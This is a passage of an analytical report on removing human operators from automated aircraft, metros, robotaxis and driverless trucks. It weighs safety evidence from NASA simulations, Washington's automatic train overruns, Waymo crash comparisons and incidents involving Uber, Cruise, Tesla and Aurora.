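Extended minimum-crew operations would leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Both would be in their seats for take-off and landing. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight. The European manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to examine the idea in 2017, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus said the technology would be ready on some of its aircraft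 by 2025, and worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on long flights with a reduced crew. In 2021 Airbus's chief executive called the A350 freighter a possible "candidate" for single-pilot flying, Freeze reports.

In a 2017 NASA experiment described in *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), 36 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque in pairs, in pairs with one pilot resting, and alone. Some flights were normal, and others had faults such as a fuel leak or runaway rudder trim. Every pilot landed safely, even when alone. But on the flights with faults, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than either kind of pair. They dropped tasks and missed steps, and generally rated the safety of these flights as completely unacceptable. The cockpit had no new technology, so the experiment shows what happens if an airline removes a pilot from a current aircraft, but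 doesn't test the cockpit that manufacturers want to build.

EASA then commissioned a risk assessment from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, published as *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). To go ahead, either proposal had to be as safe as flying with two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the finding that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The magazine FLYER reports that this finding also covered the cruise-only proposal. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current technology could not adequately reduce, including incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. Its headline goes further than the finding, which leaves open whether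 a redesigned cockpit could make single-pilot flying as safe.

By January 2025, EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). Work on cockpit automation continues. In September 2026, developers demonstrated AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne, and EASA was moving towards specific requirements for different uses of AI (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

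### Incapacitation and unrecorded interventions

When airlines removed the flight engineer, two people who could land the aircraft remained. If they also remove the second pilot, there may be nobody to land it when the remaining pilot is incapacitated. The Task Force found ten incapacitations on two-person jets in the 1970s, and its accident rates imply that those jets made about 16 million departures. That is one incapacitation in about 1.6 million flights, or one in 3.2 million with one pilot aboard instead of two. ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) cites seven fatal accidents in about 31 million airline flights worldwide in 2022, or one in 4.4 million. If every incapacitation of a lone pilot ended in a crash, the fatal accident rate would more than double. The incapacitation figures are old and come from short flights, but they suggest that automation would have to take over and land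 safely nearly every time.

Some aircraft could land themselves in 1981, and the Task Force urged airports to improve their guidance equipment to support this. Automatic landing shows how skilled a machine can be at its best. But an aircraft without a conscious pilot would also have to reliably recognize the emergency, choose an airport and cope with anything else that had gone wrong.

ALPA's other main argument is that pilots prevent many accidents. It estimates that pilots deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights and that 99.9994% of the malfunctions they handle do not end in an accident. It puts the number of these successes at 50 million. ALPA adds that no safety reporting system records how often pilots step in to correct the automation, because pilots regard this as routine. Werfelman reports that the NASA researchers similarly said investigators have data on how often people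 contribute to accidents but none on how often pilots prevent them.

A removal threshold is hard to calculate for pilots. The bill-paying firm can count its clerk's corrections and estimate d, the share of errors the clerk catches, but when a pilot corrects the autopilot and the flight lands on time, there may be nothing to count. Accident records include the crew's failures but few of its successes, so they make the automation look better than it is.

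ALPA's 50 million does not fill this gap, because it counts malfunctions that ended well with two pilots without showing how many would have ended badly with one. The union's figures are compatible with a lone pilot crashing after one in a million of these malfunctions, which would mean the second pilot prevented 50 accidents, or after one in 10,000, which would mean 5,000.

Individual rescues have the same limitation. Freeze describes an Eastern DC-9 that rolled to the right after leaving Atlanta in 1984, when a device that reverses engine thrust opened by accident. The two pilots had no procedure for this, but they shut down the engine and landed safely. They saved the aircraft, but nobody knows whether one pilot could have done the same. They had no flight engineer, though ALPA had wanted one on new jets three years earlier.

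Supporters of smaller crews reply that little happens during the cruise, that airlines would save on pay and training while pilots are scarce, and that crews have been shrinking for decades. Forbes BiH notes that crews in the 1950s also included a navigator and a radio operator. The first argument is the strongest, because using one pilot only during the cruise would keep two at the controls for take-off and landing, when most accidents happen. Some of the NASA pilots also thought that a proper rest during the cruise could reduce fatigue. But these arguments leave open what happens if the pilot on duty collapses or falls asleep, and past reductions in crew size are not evidence that the next one is safe.

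### What set the dates

Technology made it possible to do without the engineer by 1965, when the FAA judged that two people could manage the DC-9. When each airline dropped the position then depended heavily on union power. Pilots at United kept a third person in the 737 for about 13 years after it entered service there, while pilots elsewhere gave up the third crew member much earlier. Labour costs gave airlines a reason to want the change throughout, but they alone do not explain why one carrier made it in 1971 and another in 1981. The union also forced the government to review the DC-9-80 when it did, but could not control the outcome. McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that either side cared only about money or jobs, and noted that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

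No one could measure precisely how much the disputed crew member added to safety in either 1981 or 2025, but the burden of proof had changed sides. In 1981 the FAA held that it had to approve any design that met its standards, and ALPA could not show that a third person would help, so the uncertainty favoured removal. In 2025 it favoured keeping the second pilot, because those who wanted to remove one had to show that safety would not suffer.

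By 1981 two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, while single-pilot airliners have no such record. Almost all of those departures were possible only because the FAA had approved the first two-person jets based on workload tests. By the rule of three, single-pilot airliners would need about 13 million flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatal accident rate was no worse than the worldwide rate of 2022. Airlines cannot begin to collect that record until a regulator approves the first flights.

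Unions still have influence. In 2018 ALPA organized more than 5,000 messages to Congress in 48 hours against a plan to fund research on single-pilot cargo flights, and Congress dropped the plan. The European pilots' unions also opposed smaller crews, but the finding on equivalent safety gave EASA a separate reason to wait. Reliability has probably mattered more in decisions about the second pilot than it did in those about the engineer, especially the reliability of whatever would take over if a pilot collapsed.

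The FAA has recently brought back the second pilot on some small business jets. For about 40 years it had allowed specially trained pilots to fly certain Cessna Citations alone, although it had certified these aircraft for two. On 28 September 2026 it announced the end of these exemptions, which affects about 1,250 aircraft according to Comoglio's *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026). The FAA had found incomplete training records, improper checks of pilots and some falsified records, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*. It also estimated that, with one pilot, these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of other Citations flown by one pilot. Both groups had only one pilot, so the comparison can't show how many of the accidents a second pilot would have prevented.

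## Driverless metros

Metros in 60 cities now run some trains with no staff aboard, while airliners still carry two pilots. A train in trouble can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft must still land if its only pilot collapses. Most metro lines keep a driver or attendant on the train, including some whose equipment can run trains without one.

### The four grades of automation

Railways divide automation into four grades, according to which tasks staff do and which are automated. The table follows the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2019), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), and adds a column for obstacles. The examples come from Shinde and Marinov's *Examining the Impact of Metro Expansion and Automation on Driver Resources*.

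| Grade | Departure and stopping | Closing the doors | Obstacles on the track | Emergencies and faults | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Tyne and Wear Metro |
| 2 | Machine | Driver | Driver | Driver | Paris line 3 |
| 3 | Machine | Attendant | Barriers or sensors | Attendant | Docklands Light Railway, London |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Barriers or sensors | Machine and control room | Dubai Metro |

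All four grades include automatic train protection, which brakes a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast. At grade 1, a person drives and this system checks the driver. At grade 2, a computer drives while the driver monitors the instruments and the track, according to a description quoted by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022). At grade 3, the attendant can be anywhere on the train, and at grade 4 there may be no staff aboard.

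In UITP's table, the machine alone handles disruptions at grade 4. In practice, control room staff manage them remotely, according to Community of Metros, a group of metro operators that compare their performance.

### How a line runs with nobody aboard

The driver of a grade 2 train mainly watches the track, closes the doors and deals with trouble. Builders of unattended lines kept most obstacles off the track, so they did not need a machine that could watch it as well as a driver does. A metro has its own right of way, without road crossings or other traffic. In 2018, platform screen doors also separated passengers from the track at 77% of stations on fully automated lines. Other stations relied on sensors that detect a person or object on the rails. With fewer hazards, a driver who watches the track prevents fewer accidents, and that work is worth less to the operator, even if the computer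 cannot monitor the track at all.

In *Operational Impacts of Platform Doors in Metros*, Barron, Canavan and colleagues (2018) found that platform doors added 4 to 15 seconds to each stop, based on data from 33 metro systems. On a line with 25 stops, that adds about two to six minutes to a trip. They still judged the doors' overall effect positive because the doors improve safety and prevent delays.

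The trains also need continuous control. In 2018, 72% of the automated network used communications-based train control, in which trains and trackside equipment exchange data. The system tracks each train's position and how far the train behind it can safely go. If equipment fails or a train's position becomes unknown, the system can signal that train to stop.

Stopping is the train's safe state, a condition in which it can wait without immediate danger. This makes the machine's task much easier, because it only has to detect that something is wrong, stop, and leave the rest to people. It doesn't have to work out why a door won't close or what a passenger has done to the emergency handle. This is escalation, as with the cheque that a machine can't read, but here several hundred passengers may be waiting while people resolve the problem.

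Someone still has to reach a stopped driverless train. Shinde and Marinov list jobs drivers do when a journey goes wrong, such as resetting an emergency handle, fixing a door, dealing with people on the track and leading an evacuation. On unattended lines, control-room staff and mobile teams do these jobs. Community of Metros describes "multifunctional staff" on Barcelona's automated line 9. It also found that unattended lines are generally more reliable than conventional ones, but that incidents on them can be harder to manage. A stopped train is also safe only while the control system detects it.

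### From new lines to old ones

Metro automation began in 1981. According to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), 13 cities had at least one fully automated line by 2000, and 60 did at the end of 2023. Those 60 cities had 2,279 km of automated line, or 11% of the world's metro length. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports a total of only 1,686 km for the same year, from a count by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger. The two counts evidently include different things. Six automated lines have since opened in Riyadh.

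Fully automated metros have grown fast, but more slowly than the industry expected. In its 2018 report, UITP forecast that the existing 1,026 km would grow by another 2,000 km within five years. Its later figures imply that about 1,250 km were added. Between 2020 and 2023, the world's metros grew by some 3,160 km, and the fully automated part grew by about 1,000 km. About two-thirds of the new network therefore opened with staff on its trains, or more if some of the automated growth came from converting older lines.

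Conversions of existing lines are rare. Nuremberg completed one in 2009 and Paris converted line 1 in 2012. In 2018, UITP expected conversions to provide less than 7% of future growth in driverless metros. An operator has to replace the signalling, renew or heavily modify the trains and fit barriers to old platforms while passengers continue to use the line. According to International Railway Journal, UITP says operators can recover the investment within a decade if they convert when the old equipment is due for replacement anyway. This is a best-case estimate from a body that represents the industry.

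London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* argues that full automation requires uniform signalling, uniform trains and stations without curves, none of which London has. On lines like these, automation could be reliable enough to replace drivers years before replacing them saved money, because the savings would also have to cover rebuilding the railway, a cost that the simple removal threshold leaves out. A new line avoids that cost, and it has no existing drivers whose jobs a union might defend, as American pilots defended the flight engineer's job.

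### What the comparisons can show

Community of Metros found that unattended lines are more reliable, based on the experience of 15 operators that were running or planning them in 2016. Their automated lines tend to be new, with new trains and platform doors, while many conventional lines are decades old, so some of the difference in reliability must come from age. Researchers can't randomly assign passengers or cities to driverless lines, so comparing one line before and after automation is more informative, although the comparison usually includes the effect of new equipment too.

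Washington offers a comparison of this kind for grade 2, because it switched existing trains from manual to automatic driving and kept an operator on every train. The city's transit authority, WMATA, reported in its *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) that a trip along the whole Red Line now took 66 minutes instead of 70. The share of passengers arriving on time rose by 2% in March 2025. WMATA expected to save about $7 million a year once all lines had changed over, because faster trips would let it run the same service with fewer trains.

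The safety evidence is weaker. WMATA pointed out that no automatic train had passed a red signal since December 2024, while trains on the manual lines had done so three times. But the trains on the manual lines also made about five times as many station stops. If violations are proportional to stops, a computer no better than a human driver would have had about 0.6 violations on average, so a count of zero would be more likely than not.

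The word "driverless" also makes the evidence on staffing seem clearer than it is. Community of Metros compared the number of staff with the number of stations and trains in service, and found that some operators with grade 4 equipment put an attendant on every train for tasks such as helping passengers. It calls this "attended GoA4" (GoA stands for grade of automation). These operators either moved staff from the cab into the passenger cars or hired them to work there from the start, although the equipment did not require it.

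### Washington's return to manual driving

Washington's Metro trains could drive themselves when the system opened in 1976. In 2009 an automatic train on the Red Line ran into a stopped one, killing nine people and injuring 80, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025). The moving train had an operator in its cab, who was among the dead. WMATA then suspended automatic driving on every line.

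Investigators traced the crash to a loss of train detection in the control system (Railway Age, *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*, 2025). The stopped train was in its safe state, but the system no longer detected it. Automatic driving was not the cause, according to Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025), yet WMATA drove its trains by hand for 15 years. This precaution made some sense at first, because a driver may see a train ahead that the equipment has missed, but the detection fault still had to be fixed separately.

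Before automatic driving could resume, WMATA had to satisfy the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent regulator. According to a report filed with the Virginia General Assembly, WMATA had to identify and reduce the hazards through a formal safety certification, which WMSC oversaw for years. WMATA restored automatic driving, automatic doors and the original design speeds in stages (its *Rail Operations and Safety Update* sets out the plan). WMSC's *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025) records that operators had to complete a course and wear a badge sticker showing that they had done so. Automatic trains began carrying passengers on the Red Line on 15 December 2024.

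The trains soon began to overshoot stations. By late January the Red Line had had 133 overruns, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). WMATA suspected that operators were causing overruns by pressing two buttons that override the computer, one that stops the train and one that cancels a programmed station stop. It told operators when not to press them. It also found that equipment on one series of cars was detecting trackside markers that weren't there, which explained 46 overruns at a single station.

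In April 2025 the regulator refused to let WMATA extend automatic driving to other lines, saying that the system "cannot be relied upon to make station stops at fixed locations", as quoted in WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* (2025). Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* (2025) reports that about 38% of the overruns were by three or more cars. WMATA replied that its trains had stopped at the right marker in 99.97% of 674,249 automatic stops.

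The computer overran stations roughly 12 times as often as human operators did. WMATA counted 212 overruns in those automatic stops, or about one in 3,200. Over the same months it counted 90 in manual driving, or about one in 40,000 at the system's usual 1.15 million stops a month. Two other transit agencies that WMATA consulted reported 99.98% accuracy, close to its own figure, but neither counted overruns as safety events. In Washington an overrunning train skips the station, so most overruns make passengers miss a stop rather than injure them, and everyone on board notices at once.

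The regulator changed its mind within weeks. It approved the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May, and in the first ten days they had 37% fewer overruns than the Red Line. On 12 June it approved the remaining three lines on six conditions, listed in WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025):

- finish correcting the antennas on the 7000-series cars
- disable the button that cancels a station stop on those cars
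- keep analysing overruns and record their causes and remedies
- check that staff follow the rules, and report the results
- submit a technical analysis covering at least 180 days of automatic driving on all lines
- review operator training in light of the overruns, and revise it where needed

Automatic driving returned to the whole system on 15 June, for the first time since 2009 (WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver* (2025)). Trains in automatic mode overran stations 580 times that month, compared with 13 overruns in June 2024, when people drove every train. Ten good days on two lines had been weak evidence of how automatic driving would perform on the others. The regulator did not withdraw its approval, and WMATA addressed the overruns station by station. At Arlington Cemetery, for instance, it lowered the approach speed from 65 to 50 mph.

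Reliability on this measure got worse as automation spread, so it can't be what persuaded the regulator. The decision is easier to understand given that each overrun had minor consequences and an operator was still in the cab. Operators remain responsible for passengers' safety, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line*, and they drive by hand in bad weather, when trains share a single track and when people are working on the line. However, one of the remedies, disabling the cancel button, reduced operators' control by removing an override that had itself been causing errors.

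### Passengers and the open railway

Operators also keep staff aboard because passengers seem to want them. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2026) asked 519 European residents which grade of automation they would find most acceptable. Of these, 47% chose grade 3, which has an attendant, 36% chose grade 2, 10% chose grade 1, and 7% chose fully unattended trains.

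Lo and colleagues interpret the 7% as the share of people who accept unattended trains, but a person who likes grade 3 best may still be willing to ride at grade 4. When respondents to the same survey were asked about human and autonomous driving, 53% had no preference, 35% preferred a human and 12% preferred the machine. The respondents were volunteers from social media and members of a paid panel. Of them, 61% were male, nearly half were from southern Europe, and 30% worked in rail or had friends or family who did. Lo and colleagues also review earlier studies. In a survey by Cogan and colleagues, the order of preference was similar, with 53% for grade 3 and 13% for grade 4. In other studies, passengers worried about being alone during an assault or a medical emergency, which better driving software would not address.

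On an ordinary railway, a driverless train also has to sense its surroundings. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch trial on 8 km of main line between Hengelo and Enschede, with level crossings and other traffic. From June to September 2025, a converted passenger train made 49 autonomous runs, covering 392 km without passengers. A safety driver and other test staff were on board, and a remote driver in Utrecht could take over in some tests. As on a metro, the safe state was to stop. The train braked when the cameras' processing unit failed or when it lost its position, and it did not move again until the fault cleared.

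At first, the safety driver had to step in when the collision-avoidance system handled obstacles badly or the train would not restart after stopping at a station. Once the engineers had fixed these problems, the system detected every obstacle in its path. Those tests took place at 20 km/h in daylight and good weather, and included at least ten runs towards a mannequin. Ten detections in ten runs are not enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the system misses a person one time in four.

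The detector's range was a greater limitation. The stereo camera used on the moving train could reliably detect a person up to 50 metres away. Braakman and colleagues calculate that the train needs 50 metres to stop from 34 km/h and 247 metres from 80 km/h. On the same assumptions, it would need about 580 metres from the line's top speed of 125 km/h. A human driver can't always stop in time at that speed either, but the detector would leave the train even less room. Metros avoid the problem by closing off their track, but a main line with level crossings can be only partly closed off. Driverless road vehicles have no closed track, and their operators rely on remote staff when the software has low confidence.

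## Robotaxis and driverless trucks

A robotaxi is a taxi that a computer drives. While the developer is testing it, a trained employee called a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Removing this person is riskier than removing a metro driver, because roads have cyclists, roadworks and other traffic, and a car that stops in the wrong place can cause a crash. But removing the safety driver also makes the business viable, since a robotaxi with one costs as much in wages as an ordinary taxi and much more in equipment.

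By the removal-threshold calculation, a company may save money by removing the safety driver while its software is still no safer than human drivers. Suppose a safety driver costs $25 an hour and the car averages 25 mph, which comes to $1 million per million miles. According to Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If the software alone had the same rate and the safety driver prevented half of its crashes, the company would spend about $530,000 on the driver for each crash prevented. At Waymo's own rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would spend about $3 million. Many injury crashes cost a company less than either amount.

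### Before the first empty seat

Before that step, Waymo tested in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). In simulation, engineers can repeat a near-miss thousands of times with small changes. On a closed course, they can stage rare or dangerous events, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. On public roads, a safety driver supervises.

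Each time the safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. They can use these simulations to estimate how many crashes the driver prevented, though the estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Airlines have no such estimate for the second pilot.

The developer then removes the driver in stages, starting in an area and under conditions where it trusts the software. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015. By late 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles, most of them with a safety driver. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix that year, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

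Waymo bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its stated criterion is the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a readiness review before approval and monitoring afterwards to check whether the cars still meet the measures used for approval. Waymo now assesses each candidate software version against approval guidelines, and uses the safety case to check whether that process is adequate. One of its tests compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a sober driver who is watching the hazard.

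United Nations and European Union rules use the concept of "unreasonable risk", which is not an error rate, and take human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. The company that wants to remove the driver must therefore judge largely for itself whether doing so is safe.

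### The miles needed to prove safety

A developer could instead drive its cars until their record showed that they were safe enough. In *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles that would take. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Smith (2018) quoted this result to other safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, four days after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona.

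This is the easiest version of the test. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Proving that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes far more miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 44. A count of 44 has a standard deviation of about 6.6, and a one-sided 95% test requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths. The fleet therefore needs about 5 billion miles, which is RAND's figure for a 20% improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is fair for a handful of deaths but matters much less for 44.

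When Waymo opened its Phoenix service, it had driven about 7% of the 275 million miles, mostly with safety drivers, so it could not have measured its fatality rate before removing them. By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that this is still too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

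Developers therefore count less severe crashes. The RAND report gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, about 70 times the death rate, so a fleet without any injuries could show that its rate is no higher after about 4 million miles. But software may have a different mix of crashes than human drivers do. If it avoids most minor collisions but occasionally fails at high speed, a low injury rate will make it look less deadly than it is.

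### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's latest comparison covers five metropolitan areas and all its driverless miles to June 2026. It counts every crash of the given type in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, regardless of fault. The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
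|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury crash at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them toward the districts where its cars drive most and assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figure for serious crashes is not corrected for underreporting, but it is based on only three events, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

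The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its overall rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

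Both comparisons may make robotaxis look safer than they are. Robotaxis often drive without passengers, so a collision can injure fewer people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But this can't explain why Waymo's cars injure so few pedestrians. Other critics, cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), say that comparing a new car full of sensors with an average one mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re, an insurer that worked with Waymo, tested a version of this objection using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles of driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars.

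Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be valuable, but says nobody knows how many miles such people drive. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks combined safety figures can work as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

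Incidents on California freeways in November 2026 illustrate Koopman's point. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried the next day to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in the table's crash counts. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still called the cars an "imminent hazard" to road workers and banned them from freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city but continued freeway tests with people behind the wheel.

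Waymo has put the safety driver back in its cars on freeways. Its city record gave little evidence about freeways, which its benchmark excludes. The company has kept growing elsewhere. It has more than 4,000 cars, according to Clubic, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* gives 15 markets and more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Waymo recalled cars in May after floodwater swept one off a road in San Antonio, and said by October that it had fixed the problem, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

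### Tempe: a safety driver who was not watching

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver in the seat struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly.

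Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one. The software was driving alone for those few seconds, although Uber had not decided that it could. Safety drivers become less attentive when they monitor for long periods without incident, so they can miss the software's errors. In 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks.

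### Cruise: a crash and an incomplete account

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had removed its safety drivers and was competing with Waymo in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is meant to bring a car to safety, but it injured her further, so a car's software must determine whether to stay or move.

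Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits over the company's handling of it, accusing Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise's staff had tried to show regulators a video that included the dragging, but the connection was poor, and they did not describe that part aloud. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

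Outsiders could not easily have judged whether Cruise's cars were reliable enough. IIHS attributes 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, but it could not calculate a crash rate because it had mileage only for Waymo. The suspension depended on a single serious failure and on whether regulators could trust the company to report it. When a developer hides errors, regulators have less reason to believe the rest of its record.

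### Tesla: monitors removed without published mileage

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said he wanted to remove these monitors in much of the city by the end of the year. The first rides without them began in January 2026. That timing fits a corporate schedule better than any published safety threshold, although Tesla may have applied an internal one.

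Tesla's service then grew quickly. KEDT reports that the company had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, when it opened in San Antonio. It also operates in Florida. Tesla claims its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, but this is hard to assess without knowing how many miles they have driven. By the rule of three, zero injury crashes over 0.8 million miles would be enough to show a rate below Waymo's human benchmark, and zero over 4.5 million miles would show a rate at least as low as Waymo's reported rate. Waymo's figures also include crashes that other drivers caused, while Tesla's claim covers only injuries that its taxis caused.

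### Aurora: the truck maker's objection

Aurora started a driverless freight service between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, after completing its own safety case. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for one because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora said it did not need the observer for safety and the software would still do all the driving.

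A truck maker bears part of the legal and commercial risk of a crash but gets little of the savings from removing the driver. PACCAR could therefore want a person aboard even at an error rate that Aurora considered acceptable. The two companies were also assessing different things, since good driving software doesn't guarantee that the brakes or steering will work without a person as backup.

In July 2026 Aurora introduced second-generation trucks that could run without an observer, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026). PACCAR and Volvo had still not approved operation without an observer on their trucks. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) adds that Roush, the company fitting the new equipment, aimed to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

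By October, Aurora claimed more than 500,000 driverless miles and planned to expand from about 30 trucks to 200 by the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* Most of those miles probably had an observer aboard, because the total was already close to 440,000 by the end of June. Human drivers would cause about 0.4 injuries over 500,000 miles at RAND's average of 77 per 100 million miles, so even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence of safety.

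Other truck developers are at earlier or similar stages. Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026). In August, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to overturn the rules that allowed them (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). In Nevada, a Teamsters-backed bill to require a human safety operator in heavy trucks passed the state Senate but failed in the Assembly (Hayek, *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks*, 2026). The union has so far had less success keeping drivers in trucks than American pilots once had keeping a third person in the cockpit.

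### The people who help from a distance

Robotaxi companies still employ people to handle situations the software can't resolve. When a Waymo car's software can't determine whether a lane is closed, it can send camera images to a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path. The assistant does not steer, and the software remains responsible for driving safely. Remote steering would be risky because the images and commands arrive with a delay. The car may block traffic while it waits for the assistant's response.

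One remote assistant can serve many cars. In 2023 Cruise's chief executive said that its cars needed help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each of 20 cars independently needs help 3% of the time, two or more will need help at once about 12% of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

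These ratios work only while requests are spread out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dead traffic lights at about the same time and sent requests for confirmation before crossing. The requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked streets. With a safety driver in each car, the cars would not have had to wait in a queue for confirmation.

With remote assistance, people in an office make some of the judgments a driver would make, but they do not supervise the vehicle continuously. A safety driver can notice a mistake that the software has missed, whereas a remote assistant usually responds to requests.

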